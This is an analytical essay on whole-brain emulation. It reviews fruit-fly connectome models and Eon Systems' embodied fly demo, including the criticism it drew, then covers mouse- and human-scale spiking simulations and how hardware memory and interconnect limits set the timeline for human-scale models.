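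In *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018), Logan Collins argued that insects should be the next step. Insects have small brains but complex behaviour. Honeybees, for example, can count, remember for months and tell one another where food is. Collins expected a working insect emulation to persuade funders that a human one was not too ambitious, and thought it achievable within 20 years, by about 2038. It would include multi-compartment neurons, plasticity, glia and hormones, because Collins considered integrate-and-fire neurons "almost certainly too far simplified". Eight years later, researchers have the wiring diagrams, but they build whole-brain models from integrate-and-fire neurons.

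### Three maps

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the brain of one adult female fruit fly. The connectome, known as FlyWire, contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them, or 42% of the about 130 million synapses that software detected in the images. The others have at least one end on a fragment that nobody has joined to a neuron.

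Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. Imaging took 13 months on seven electron microscopes, and proofreading took an estimated 44 person-years. The map has 166,691 neurons. For 40.1% of its synaptic connections, both the sending and the receiving neuron have been proofread, about the same share as in the map of the female brain. Most of the gaps are on the receiving side, where the map assigns 42% of sites to a neuron, compared with 94% on the sending side.

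A third connectome, BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord), comes from a female. When it appeared as a preprint, it was the first to cover the whole central nervous system of an animal with limbs. About 1,300 descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the cord, and about 1,800 ascending neurons carry them back, according to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. The brain-only map contains only the parts of these cells above the neck.

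The missing synapses affect the model's accuracy more than the computing power it needs. With 130 million synapses instead of 50 million, the time-based estimate for a point-neuron fly brain rises from 2.5 to about 6.5 teraFLOP/s, still less than 1% of one modern GPU's capacity. If the losses are spread evenly, a modeller can compensate by making every remaining synapse stronger. But if some cell types lose more synapses than others, their relative influence in the model will be wrong, and strengthening every synapse by the same factor won't correct it.

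Like the worm's connectomes, the maps also leave out neuropeptides, receptors and the electrical properties of cells. They do not show gap junctions either. Software predicts each neuron's neurotransmitter from the appearance of its synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues consider these predictions highly accurate overall but warn that any single one may be wrong.

### One equation for every neuron

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) turned the female connectome into a running model. The model has 127,400 neurons instead of the full 139,255 because it is based on an earlier version of the map. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports that the optic lobes, which process vision, were about 80% complete in that version, and that most of the missing cells were photoreceptors.

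Every cell is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with the same two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here v is the cell's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it has recently received. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the cell spikes, returns to −52 and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike changes g in each receiving cell by

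number of synapses × 0.275 mV × (+1 or −1)

The number of synapses comes from the connectome. The sign is −1 for neurons predicted to release GABA or glutamate and +1 for all others, including those predicted to release dopamine or serotonin.

By these equations, one spike at one synapse raises the receiving cell's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. A resting cell's voltage must rise by 7 millivolts for it to fire, so about 160 synapses have to be active at almost the same moment. A neuron with a handful of synapses onto another therefore has little effect on it unless many others fire at the same time.

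Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one value, the 0.275 millivolts. They took the other constants from earlier measurements and models, and chose this one so that a moderately strong taste of sugar would drive a feeding neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum firing rate. MN9 makes the fly lift its proboscis, the tube it feeds through.

No neuron in the model fires unless the experimenter stimulates something. This keeps the simulation simple, but inhibition then has no effect on a cell that is not already receiving excitation. A real fly's brain is always active, and the model cannot reproduce the way some neurons act by releasing others from constant inhibition.

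### Feeding, grooming and the 91%

When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired. When they shuffled the connection weights, it fired in only one of 100 simulations, compared with all of them when the weights were correct. Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and trigger feeding. The model got the response to sugar right for all ten, and the ability to trigger feeding right for eight.

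In a less selective test, the researchers activated 106 cell types from the brain's feeding region, one at a time, in the model and in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and ten of them did. Four of the 95 types predicted to have no effect also caused extension. The model was thus right about 101 of the 106 types, and it identified ten of the 14 that cause extension.

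In the model, a group of taste neurons named after the receptor Ir94e suppressed MN9, though not enough to cancel a strong taste of sugar. Researchers had expected otherwise, because these neurons seemed to attract flies to mildly salty food. Shiu and colleagues then activated the neurons with light in living flies, which became less willing to feed on weak sugar solution but still accepted strong solution.

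The model also did well on grooming, though nobody had adjusted it for this. Touch sensors in the antennae activate a small chain of neurons that makes the fly clean them. Two groups of these sensors connect directly to the same neuron in the chain, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would excite it strongly, and calcium imaging confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons block the second group's signal, an effect that a count of direct connections would have missed.

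The 91% accuracy that press reports quote for the fly emulation comes from this paper. It is the share of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming that agreed with experiments. The model had no body, so the figure does not measure how well a simulated fly behaves.

The screen of 106 cell types also inflates the 91%, because most of them have no effect on the proboscis. A model that always predicted "no effect" would have been correct for 92 of them, or 87%. Without the screen, the accuracy is 84%, or about 49 of the remaining 58 predictions. This is still a strong result for a model with one adjusted value, the strength of the synapses. The overall accuracy falls only to 85% when every synapse is made 30% weaker, and to 88% when every synapse is made 30% stronger.

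The model's results are more sensitive to the sign rule. If glutamate excites instead of inhibiting, bitter tastes no longer suppress feeding in the model, and the share of false alarms in the screen rises from 1% to 16%. Shiu and colleagues also traced some errors to biology that the model leaves out. The model wrongly predicted that a cell type called Usnea was unimportant for feeding. When they blocked an enzyme that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, flies fed less, as they do when Usnea is silenced.

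### Training the missing values

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to find the unknown properties of neurons separately for each cell type, whereas Shiu and colleagues gave every cell the same properties.

The model covers the part of the visual system that detects motion. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, arranged in 721 repeating columns, one for each facet of the simulated eye. The model's neurons send graded signals because many cells in the early visual system do not spike. The connectome fixes which cells connect and by how many synapses. The program had to find each cell type's resting voltage and response time, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of connected types. These come to 734 values, compared with more than a million if the wiring were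 unknown too.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model on video clips to estimate how each part of the scene was moving. They used no recordings of neurons for training, so they could test the model against published recordings. They trained 50 versions from different starting values and compared the best ten with the results of 26 studies. Together, the ten versions correctly predicted whether a cell prefers light or dark for all 32 cell types where the answer is known. They also identified T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors.

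With the fly's wiring but random values in place of trained ones, the model still predicted whether cells prefer light or dark, but did poorly at predicting which direction of motion they prefer. Even after training, a T4 cell that responds to upward motion in real flies preferred downward motion in some of the 50 versions and had no preference in others. The versions with the correct direction performed the task best, but their average error was only 0.4% lower than that of the versions with the opposite direction. A difference this small would be a weak guide to the preferred direction of a cell that nobody had recorded.

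A few recordings can settle such cases. If researchers keep only the versions of the model in which the T4 cell prefers upward motion, those versions also get two of its input cells right. This suggests that modellers may not need to record every cell type. But the model must be trained on a task, and a task for the fly's whole brain is much harder to define than motion detection, which is unusually easy.

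Lappalainen and colleagues combined partial maps from two datasets into one pattern and repeated it across the eye, so the model is also not a copy of any one fly's eye. It leaves out gap junctions and neuromodulators, and represents only one of the many things the visual system does.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. A cloud of dots shaped like a fly's brain flickers beside it. Within days the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model had already appeared in *Nature* in 2024 and that only its connection to a body was new. It also reported that Eon plans to emulate a mouse next.

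Eon Systems explained the system in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team includes Philip Shiu, who led the work on the 2024 brain model. Most of the system's parts came from earlier research.

| Part | Origin | What it does in the demo |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | Shiu and colleagues | turns taste and touch signals into activity in output neurons |
| Vision | Lappalainen and colleagues | activates visual neurons in the brain model, with little effect on behaviour |
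| Body | NeuroMechFly, a published fly model with 87 joints | senses the virtual world and moves through it |
| Leg control | NeuroMechFly's controllers, slightly modified | coordinates the six legs |
| Link between brain and body | Eon Systems | converts sensations into neural activity and neural activity into commands |

The brain model and the virtual body run in alternating 15-millisecond steps. When the fly touches sugar or collects simulated dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. After each brain step, the program reads the activity of a few output neurons that the team chose by hand and converts it into commands for the body. The neuron types DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 sets the forward speed, aDN1 starts grooming and MN9 starts feeding.

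The 15-millisecond exchange is quick enough for steering, since a fly takes about 90 milliseconds to complete a step. It would be too slow for the fly's fastest escape reflex, in which a motor neuron fires within about 0.3 milliseconds of the neuron that triggers it. Eon Systems acknowledges that the exchange may be too slow for some behaviours, and the virtual fly does not yet flee from threats.

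The brain model sends commands such as "faster" or "left" to separate controllers, which move the legs. Researchers had trained these controllers to imitate the walking of real flies. In a living fly, the nerve cord controls the legs with 15,000 to 20,000 neurons, none of which are in the demo.

Eon Systems acknowledges most of these limitations. The company calls the visual activity "somewhat decorative", says its team chose the mapping between neurons and movements somewhat arbitrarily, and lists learning, hunger and hormones among the missing features. It also warns that the demo does not prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour. These statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that the company had uploaded a fly.

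The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* makes the most damaging objection, that a short script with the same body and controllers would produce much the same video. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video therefore can't show whether the brain model is doing anything useful. Eon Systems could have tested this by shuffling the connectome and running the demo again, but its account reports no such test.

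Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* goes further and suggests that even a random signal could look like a fly's behaviour after passing through the controllers. This is plausible for the walking, since the controllers turn almost any command into a well-formed step, but less so for the whole sequence, because a fly steered at random would rarely reach the food. Either way, the foundation is right that modellers should compare activity in the simulated brain with activity in real flies, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

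Andregg answered such criticism by telling The Verge that uploading is not "a binary concept" and has different levels. According to the essay, Shiu's model would then already have been a partial upload in 2024, before it had a body. This is right, and adding the body changes little, because the minimum requirements for a brain emulation concern the brain model.

The brain model nearly meets those requirements. Its wiring, neuron model and time resolution qualify. The published version includes 127,400 of the 139,255 neurons in the finished map, which meets the older threshold of 90% but not the newer one of 95%. It falls further short on cell-type diversity. The connectome distinguishes more than 8,400 types, but in the model they differ only in their wiring and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons, and even cells that never spike in a real fly are modeled as spiking neurons.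 Eon's fly could fairly be described as nearly a minimal emulation of the brain, attached to a robot-like body. The word "upload" suggests a copy of a particular animal with its memories, which nobody has attempted.

### Adding the nerve cord

Since March, several groups have simulated connectomes that include the nerve cord. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a model of 172,433 cells from the BANC map and kept Shiu's values for every constant. They chose 15 pathways whose function is known from experiments and wrote down what would count as success before testing each one. Seven passed, including the response to sugar, its suppression by bitter tastes, and the signal from neurons that detect an approaching object to the giant fibre, which triggers escape.

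Some of the failures have clear causes. In a living fly, the giant fibre triggers the jump muscle's motor neuron mainly through gap junctions. The connectome shows only 13 ordinary synapses between these cells, too few to have any effect in the model. When Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand to represent the gap junctions, the motor neuron fired. More generally, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2% of the synapses onto its target.

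The model's sense of smell was badly wrong at first. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which store smell memories. In the model it activated 68% of them, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. One contributing error involved a large neuron called APL, which normally inhibits the Kenyon cells. The software had predicted the wrong neurotransmitter for APL, so it excited them instead. But the main cause was a group of excitatory neurons earlier in the pathway. Minnick and colleagues had to reduce the strength of these neurons' synapses to 15% of the original value to get realistic activity.

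They then put the network, with its original values, into the NeuroMechFly body and had it search for 32 odour sources across nine arenas with walls.

| Version of the fly | Sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired, with each neuron's number of connections and signs unchanged | 18% |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body, the centre for smell memory | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
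| Same leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

Unlike Eon's demo, this experiment compares the real wiring with a shuffled version, and the difference is large. But the wiring may contribute less to the navigation than the table suggests. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt a published odour-navigation model, almost certainly this one, judging by the description. In the rebuilt version, a rule written by the modellers steered the fly, and the network supplied only one number, for whether the odour was attractive or repellent. If this is correct, shuffling the wiring spoils the navigation by corrupting that number. The result would then show that the connectome can determine whether the fly approaches an odour, but not that it can steer the fly there.

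Muñoz Arias also mentions a demonstration in which the connectome of a worm steers the body of a fly, with a trained program translating between them. Convincing movement in a body is therefore no evidence that the brain model is right, unless the modellers show how much of the movement comes from their own additions.

*The cyborg fly* tries to do this by labelling every artificial controller and making it possible to switch each one off. Muñoz Arias ran the BANC and male connectomes, again with Shiu's equations, in simulated bodies for walking and flying. Some behaviour came from the wiring alone. Sugar on the mouthparts made the simulated fly extend its proboscis in every run. When an outside force bent a leg joint, sensors in the leg activated the motor neurons that resist the movement. This reflex still worked in almost every test when Muñoz Arias replaced the simulated muscles with motors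 or springs.

The wiring did not make either simulated fly walk. Neither could hold its body off the ground, and each tipped over when its legs began to move. With spiking neurons, the leg circuits produced a rhythm in at most 5% of 4,320 runs. When Muñoz Arias replaced the spikes with smoothly varying firing rates, the circuits produced a rhythm far more often, at 11 to 14 cycles per second, close to the stepping rate of real flies. But the six legs never coordinated. Muñoz Arias had to use NeuroMechFly's controller to make the flies walk, as Eon had done.

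Flight gave a similar result. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how Muñoz Arias used a second published simulated body, which includes the fluid dynamics of flight. Spikes sent to the flight muscles made the wings beat and could generate enough lift to carry the fly's weight, but keeping the fly stable in the air required a separately trained controller.

Simulations of the two connectomes also gave different results. A disc that grew rapidly in one eye's view, like an approaching predator, triggered the male's take-off signal in every run but never the female's. Touching an antenna made the male back away but not the female. Some of these differences may be real, but others come from the data. The BANC fly turned with a rotating pattern only when the pattern moved in one direction, probably because researchers have not identified most of the cells in the fly's left optic lobe.

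Models of the same animal can disagree. With strong sugar input, MN9 fires 1.9 times per second in the BANC model of Minnick and colleagues, but about 20 times per second in one of Muñoz Arias's tests on the same connectome, with the same equations and the same strength per synapse. The modellers filtered the raw data differently, so one model has 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses, while the other has 155,858 neurons and 41.8 million synapses. Such filtering choices can evidently change a model's output by a factor of ten.

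Another option is to train the network until it can walk. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the brain's wiring as the structure of a controller that learns to move a simulated body. This avoids the need for the missing values, but the controller may learn a way of walking that no fly uses. Lappalainen and colleagues could detect such errors because dozens of studies had recorded from the cells in their model. Researchers have far fewer recordings from the nerve cord of a walking fly.

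### How fast the models run

Computing power does not limit progress on these models. The table shows the slowdown, which is the number of seconds a computer needs to simulate one second of brain activity. The first row comes from Shiu and colleagues, and the others come from *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026).

| Hardware | Nervous system | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One thread of an ordinary processor | female brain | about 300 |
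| Ordinary processor, later measurements | female brain | 4.4–14 |
| 12 Loihi 2 neuromorphic chips | female brain | 0.054–5.8 |
| One FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits | male brain and nerve cord | 0.87 on average |

The first two rows use the same simulation software, Brian 2. Part of the gap between them may come from setting up the network, which takes a large share of a one-second run. The Loihi chips are event-driven, so their speed depends heavily on how active the brain is. They run a quiet brain 18 times faster than real time, but a very active one almost six times slower than real time.

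Ye's result is the most striking because the emulation runs on a single low-cost FPGA chip. The chip updates all 166,700 neurons every 0.1 milliseconds, or 1.7 billion updates per second, but processes a synapse only when the neuron feeding it fires. At 41 bits per neuron, the neurons' states would have taken up 6.83 megabits, more than the chip's 6.27 megabits of memory, and fetching them from external memory would have been far too slow. Ye therefore stored each neuron's state in 24 bits.

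The test input was handwritten digits shown to the simulated fly's visual neurons, so the speed applies to that level of activity. With a constantly white image, the chip fell about 8% behind real time. With compression, only 42% of the spikes exactly matched those of the uncompressed model, although the neurons' average firing rates differed by less than 0.25 spikes per second. That is accurate enough for predictions like those of Shiu and colleagues, which depend on whether a neuron fires more or less, but perhaps not for a behaviour that depends on the timing of single spikes.

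## What have simulations at mouse and human scale shown?

A single low-cost chip can run a network the size of a fly's nervous system in about real time. Supercomputers have run much larger networks. In 2025 Japan's Fugaku simulated a mouse cortex with hundreds of compartments per neuron. Two other simulated networks have as many neurons as a human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the Digital Brain, whose final version appeared in 2024, and *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with twice as many synapses. None of the three simulations uses a connectome, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse or human brain. The modellers generated the connections between individual cells at random, within limits set by coarser measurements.

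| | Mouse cortex | Digital Brain | CerebroSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2025 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Neurons | 9 million | 86 billion | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 26 billion | 47.8 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Synapses per neuron | 2,900 | 560 | 1,160 |
| Neuron model | hundreds of compartments | leaky integrate-and-fire | leaky integrate-and-fire |
| Source of the wiring | atlas of pathways between regions | MRI scans of one person | MRI scans |
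| Machine | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 14,012 GPUs | LineShine, 18,432 nodes |
| Slowdown | 32 | 65–119 | not published |

A node is one of the many separate computers that make up a supercomputer.

### A detailed mouse cortex

The mouse simulation is the smallest of the three and by far the most detailed. Fugaku needed at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, according to the technology news site GeekWire (2025). Anton Arkhipov, an Allen Institute researcher who worked on the simulation and co-wrote the 2025 report, told the site that such detailed models often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller than this one. The model has about 13% as many neurons as a whole mouse brain, where most neurons are in the cerebellum.

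The Allen Institute supplied the cells' properties from its database of cell types and the wiring between 86 regions from its connectivity atlas. The atlas shows which regions send fibres to which others, but not which individual cells connect. According to Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*, the simulation software's documentation, modellers fill this gap by writing rules for which groups of cells connect, and the software places each synapse at random on the receiving cell.

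The neurons have realistic branches, but most of their ion channels are around the cell body, and a simple artificial axon replaces the real one. The dendrites therefore probably can't produce their own spikes, although capturing such effects is one of the main reasons for using many compartments. Neulite also accepts only a constant current as input, which can keep the cortex active but can't carry a changing image or sound. Arkhipov lists detailed sensory input among the missing features, along with plasticity and neuromodulators.

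Arkhipov expects that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit in Fugaku's memory. But each node, which handled about 62 neurons in the mouse run, would have to handle about 38,000. If the running time grew in proportion, simulating one second of the macaque's brain activity would take more than five hours.

### Two networks with 86 billion neurons

Lu and colleagues started from MRI scans of one of the paper's authors. They divided the brain into 23,863 cubes, or voxels, 3 millimetres across, and gave each one neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They estimated how strongly each pair of voxels is connected using diffusion MRI, which detects the movement of water along nerve fibres. Only 0.72% of pairs had any connection. A program then drew the connections between individual neurons at random, with probabilities based on these estimates. Within the cortex, it also followed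 a pattern of layers measured in the visual cortex of cats.

The scans don't show which way signals travel along a fibre, and the model has no signal delays or learning. The strength of each synapse is a random number between 0 and 1, multiplied by a factor drawn from a distribution shared by all neurons of the same type in a voxel.

The published total of 47.8 trillion synapses probably counts every connection twice. Lu and colleagues gave each neuron an average of 1,000 incoming connections, or 100 in the cerebellum, which holds 80% of the neurons. This adds up to 23.9 trillion, half the published total. Every connection in the model acts through two types of receptor, so counting each connection once per receptor type would explain the difference. If so, the average neuron has only about 280 connections.

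On either count, the network is much sparser than a real brain. Wang and Aimone (2024) state in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* that it has roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses, but their own estimate of 10¹⁵ synapses for the brain implies a twentieth at most.

The Digital Brain slows down as its neurons become more active. Simulating one second took 65 seconds at about 7 spikes per second, 78.8 seconds at 15 and 118.8 seconds at 30. Wang and Aimone point out that many brain disorders develop over weeks or months, so researchers would like simulations to run much faster than real time. At 65 times slower than real time, simulating one week takes 15 months.

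CerebroSim builds its network in much the same way, with more synapses. It includes signal delays, drawn at random like the synaptic strengths, but its synapses never change. The computation took 48 to 49 minutes. Feng and colleagues do not report how many seconds of brain activity this covered, so the slowdown relative to real time is unknown.

### Why the processors mostly wait

Each LineShine node has a peak speed of 120.6 teraFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. The 18,432 nodes that CerebroSim used have a combined peak of 2.22 exaFLOP/s, but they sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s, or 1.1% of that. The whole machine scores almost the same on the HPCG test, at 22 petaFLOP/s. Fugaku did little better when simulating the mouse cortex. Feng and colleagues cite an estimate of 7.31 petaFLOP/s, less than 2% of what its nodes achieve on the standard TOP500 test.

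The reason is that a synapse needs very little arithmetic but a lot of data. When a neuron fires, the program looks up its list of targets and adds a number to each target's input. Suppose this takes two operations per synapse, and each synapse's target, strength and delay are stored in a 12-byte record. The fast memory in a LineShine node delivers about 8 terabytes per second, or about 670 billion records. At two operations each, the node performs 1.3 teraFLOP/s, about 1.1% of its peak. Memory speed is the limit, so a processor 100 times faster with the same memory would not finish this task any sooner. The exact match with the measured figure is luck, since the 12 bytes are an assumption and the program has other work to do.

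In practice, memory access is also less efficient than this, because the data for one neuron's targets are stored far apart and the processor keeps fetching neighbouring data that it doesn't need.

Communication between nodes causes a second delay. Each spike carries very little information but has to reach many places. In CerebroSim, the average message is 357 bytes, while network links work best with messages of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Each of the program's roughly 295,000 processes sends to about 19,000 others on average. The work is also uneven, because some brain regions are more active and better connected than others. In the Digital Brain, all the GPUs wait for the slowest one before starting the next time step.

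Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by using the time a spike takes to travel along an axon. This delay averages 76 time steps in their model, so most spikes don't have to arrive immediately. The program combines spikes heading in the same direction into one larger message and forwards it from node to node while the processors compute the next steps. With this method, the simulation ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it did with standard communication software.

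These delays make the operation-counting formula a poor guide to running time. With 300 compartments per neuron, the formula gives about 4.5 petaFLOP/s for the mouse cortex on Fugaku. The nodes used for the simulation reach about 405 petaFLOP/s on the TOP500 test, so they should have run it 90 times faster than real time. It ran 32 times slower than real time, nearly 3,000 times slower than predicted. Idle processors account for a factor of about 55. If the 7.31 petaFLOP/s describes the same run, the remaining factor of about 50 comes from operations that the formula leaves out. The simulated cells may, for example, have more kinds of ion channel than Hodgkin and Huxley's model or need shorter time steps.

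The Digital Brain shows a similar discrepancy. Its GPUs have a combined peak of around 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, judging by Wang and Aimone's comparison with an exascale machine. Even if each neuron required 100 operations per time step, the GPUs could do the arithmetic for one second of activity in a tenth of a second with 1-millisecond steps, or in one second with 0.1-millisecond steps. The fastest run took 65 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

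### Storing a brain as a seed

Memory capacity determines how large a simulated network can be. *Ready for Exascale*, from the German research alliance JARA, reports that from 2014 the simulation program NEST could handle about 1% of the human brain's neurons, with all their connections. This took the entire main memory of petascale supercomputers such as Japan's K computer. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that the same group has since scaled a spiking network to 20 billion neurons, about as many as in the human cortex, on the JUPITER supercomputer.

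The Digital Brain's GPUs have 16 gigabytes of memory each, or 224 terabytes altogether, which allows at most 9 bytes for each of the model's 23.9 trillion connections. To save space, the model adds up the currents from all synapses of one type on a neuron, so it stores four decaying currents per neuron instead of one or more per synapse. This works because currents of the same type all decay at the same rate. Lu and colleagues estimate that ten times as many synapses would require about nine times as much hardware. For the Digital Brain, that would be some 126,000 GPUs.

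CerebroSim can run without storing its synapses, by regenerating them from "random" numbers whenever they are needed. Computers produce these numbers with a fixed procedure that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Each time a neuron fires, CerebroSim calculates a seed from the neuron's number and a few other values. It uses the resulting sequence to recreate the same list of the neuron's targets, with the strength and delay of each synapse. It then delivers the spike and discards the list.

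Feng and colleagues measured the memory savings on 144 nodes that simulated 0.78% of the brain's regions. A more compact index reduced memory use to 65% of the original, and regenerating the synapses reduced it to 21.8%. The extra computation had little effect on the running time, which makes sense when the processors are mostly waiting.

This method works only because the wiring was generated at random, so the seed and the rules are enough to reproduce the full list of connections. A measured connectome is the result of an animal's genes, development and experience, and nobody knows a short procedure that would reproduce it. A program could compress it somewhat, since most connections are local and nearby cells can be given short addresses, but it would still have to store something for each synapse. The method also rules out learning, because once a synapse has changed, its strength no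 longer matches the one the seed produces, and the program must store the new value.

At 12 bytes per synapse, a measured connectome with 100 trillion synapses would take up 1.2 petabytes. It would fit in the nodes that CerebroSim used, which have about 10.6 petabytes of memory, but the connectome alone would exceed their 1.18 petabytes of fast memory. The program would have to fetch some of its data from slower memory, so it would probably spend even more time waiting.

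### How many years separate the mouse from the human?

The 2008 roadmap converts the difference in synapse count between two species into years, using the time that computing power per dollar takes to grow tenfold. If memory or communication sets the limit, the calculation should use its growth rate instead. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) estimates that every two years peak processing speed grows by a factor of 3, memory bandwidth by 1.6 and the bandwidth between chips by 1.4. Over 20 years, these rates compound to increases of 60,000-fold in processing speed, about 100-fold in memory bandwidth and about 30-fold in bandwidth between chips.

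A tenfold increase takes 2 ÷ log₁₀(growth factor over two years) years, which gives 4.2 years for processing speed, 9.8 for memory bandwidth and 13.7 for the interconnect (the links between chips). For memory capacity, Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan with Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004. El Capitan is 42,400 times as fast and has 540 times the memory, which over about 20 years is a tenfold increase in memory capacity every 7.3 years.

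The next table gives the number of years between a mouse model and a human model of the same kind. If the mouse brain has 250 billion synapses, the human brain has 400 to 4,000 times as many. The middle column uses the roadmap's ratio of 1,000.

| Resource that sets the limit | 400 times | 1,000 times | 4,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing speed | 11 years | 13 years | 15 years |
| Memory capacity | 19 years | 22 years | 26 years |
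| Memory bandwidth | 25 years | 29 years | 35 years |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 36 years | 41 years | 49 years |

The estimated gap between mouse and human models depends much more on which hardware resource is the limit than on the synapse count. If a set of chips could run a mouse model in 2026, the same number of newer chips could run a human model in about 2039 if processing speed is the limit, 2055 if it is memory bandwidth, and 2067 if it is interconnect bandwidth. Assuming an interconnect limit instead of a processing limit therefore more than triples the gap, while a tenfold error in the number of human synapses changes it by less than half. A mouse has 5,000 times as many synapses as a fly, and the gap between their models is 16 years for processing and 36 for memory bandwidth. An interconnect figure would mean little here because a fly model fits on one chip.

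The longer gaps in the table assume that the number of chips stays the same, because the growth rates describe hardware and don't account for price. A laboratory with more money can buy 1,000 times as many chips, which together have 1,000 times the memory and memory bandwidth. Lu and colleagues used 14,012 GPUs rather than waiting for better ones. Better software can also shorten the wait. If communication were the only limit, the speed-up that Feng and colleagues got from bundling spikes would equal three to eight years of interconnect growth.

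Extra chips help more with size than with speed. When Feng and colleagues increased the number of nodes running their whole-brain network from 4,608 to 18,432, it ran almost four times as fast, an efficiency of 94%. Half a brain on the larger number of nodes reached only 71%, because each node had too little computing to do while it waited for messages. A mouse-sized network would presumably do worse still. For a given network, adding nodes therefore eventually hardly reduces the slowdown, and faster links become essential. The 41-year figure is more relevant to running a human model quickly than to running one at all.

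The real simulations didn't appear in the table's order either. The human-scale Digital Brain came a year before the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, because Lu and colleagues chose a much simpler neuron. To simulate 86 billion neurons in as much detail as the mouse cortex, with the same number of nodes and the same slowdown, each node would need almost 10,000 times the capacity. That is 17 years of growth in processing speed, 39 in memory bandwidth or 54 in interconnect bandwidth.

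### Comparing the models with real brains

Of the three models, only the Digital Brain comes with a numerical comparison to a living brain. Lu and colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. At rest, the model's signal in each voxel had an average correlation of 0.93 with the signal from the author's brain, after they shifted the two signals by 1.6 seconds to get the best match. But they had fitted the model to this same recording, adjusting its synapse strengths as the scan went on, so the correlation mainly shows that the fitting method works.

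The visual task is a better test. The author looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each one was. Lu and colleagues adjusted the input to the model's primary visual area until the signal there had a correlation above 0.98 with the scan, and left the other regions as they were in the resting state. The correlation across the whole brain was 0.53, ranging from 0.35 in the brainstem to 0.79 in the cerebellum. It was higher in regions with more connections to the visual area.

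This is some evidence that the coarse wiring carries the signal to roughly the right places. But activity in different parts of a real brain tends to rise and fall together, especially when a person sees one picture after another, so a much simpler model with the same wiring and one equation per voxel might do equally well. Lu and colleagues report no such comparison.

They also predicted the author's ratings from the model's activity, using a formula fitted to the author's real brain activity and ratings. The predicted and real ratings had a correlation of 0.575. The model's visual input also came from the scan, so the prediction doesn't show that the simulated brain can judge a picture.

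None of these tests depends on having 86 billion neurons. Lu and colleagues fitted the model using a version with 200 million neurons, each with 100 connections, and found that larger versions produce highly consistent MRI signals. Comparing the model's signals with the scan therefore can't distinguish the full network from one with 1/430 as many neurons. They acknowledge that matching MRI signals is limited evidence of the model's value to neuroscience.

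The evidence for CerebroSim is weaker. Feng and colleagues show the spikes of 5,638 neurons, about one in every 15 million simulated, in a "normal" and an "epileptic" version of the network. The epileptic version fires in more irregular clusters. They don't compare either version with recordings from a person, and they mention an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking models and functional MRI.

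The Allen Institute presents the Fugaku run as a technical milestone, and its announcement describes no test against recordings from mice. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a successful run does not show whether the model is accurate or complete, and that realistic simulations would need much more experimental data.

### Why the human came before the worm

To run a network, modellers need a value for every connection, but the values don't have to be right. At human scale, they can draw the values at random, so only the size of the computer limits the size of the network. A laptop could easily run 300 randomly connected neurons, but researchers wouldn't accept the result as a model of the worm, because the worm's real wiring has been known since 1986 and they can compare the model with individual, named cells.

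Nobody can test a human model in this way. Electrodes record from at most thousands of neurons at once, and an MRI voxel in the Digital Brain contains 3.6 million on average, as many as in 26 fly brains. An error that would be obvious in a worm, such as a neuron exciting its neighbour when it should inhibit it, is lost in the voxel's average. The most informative results from the fly models came when researchers shuffled the wiring and the behaviour broke down. That test can't be applied to the connections between individual cells in the human-scale networks, because those connections are already random.

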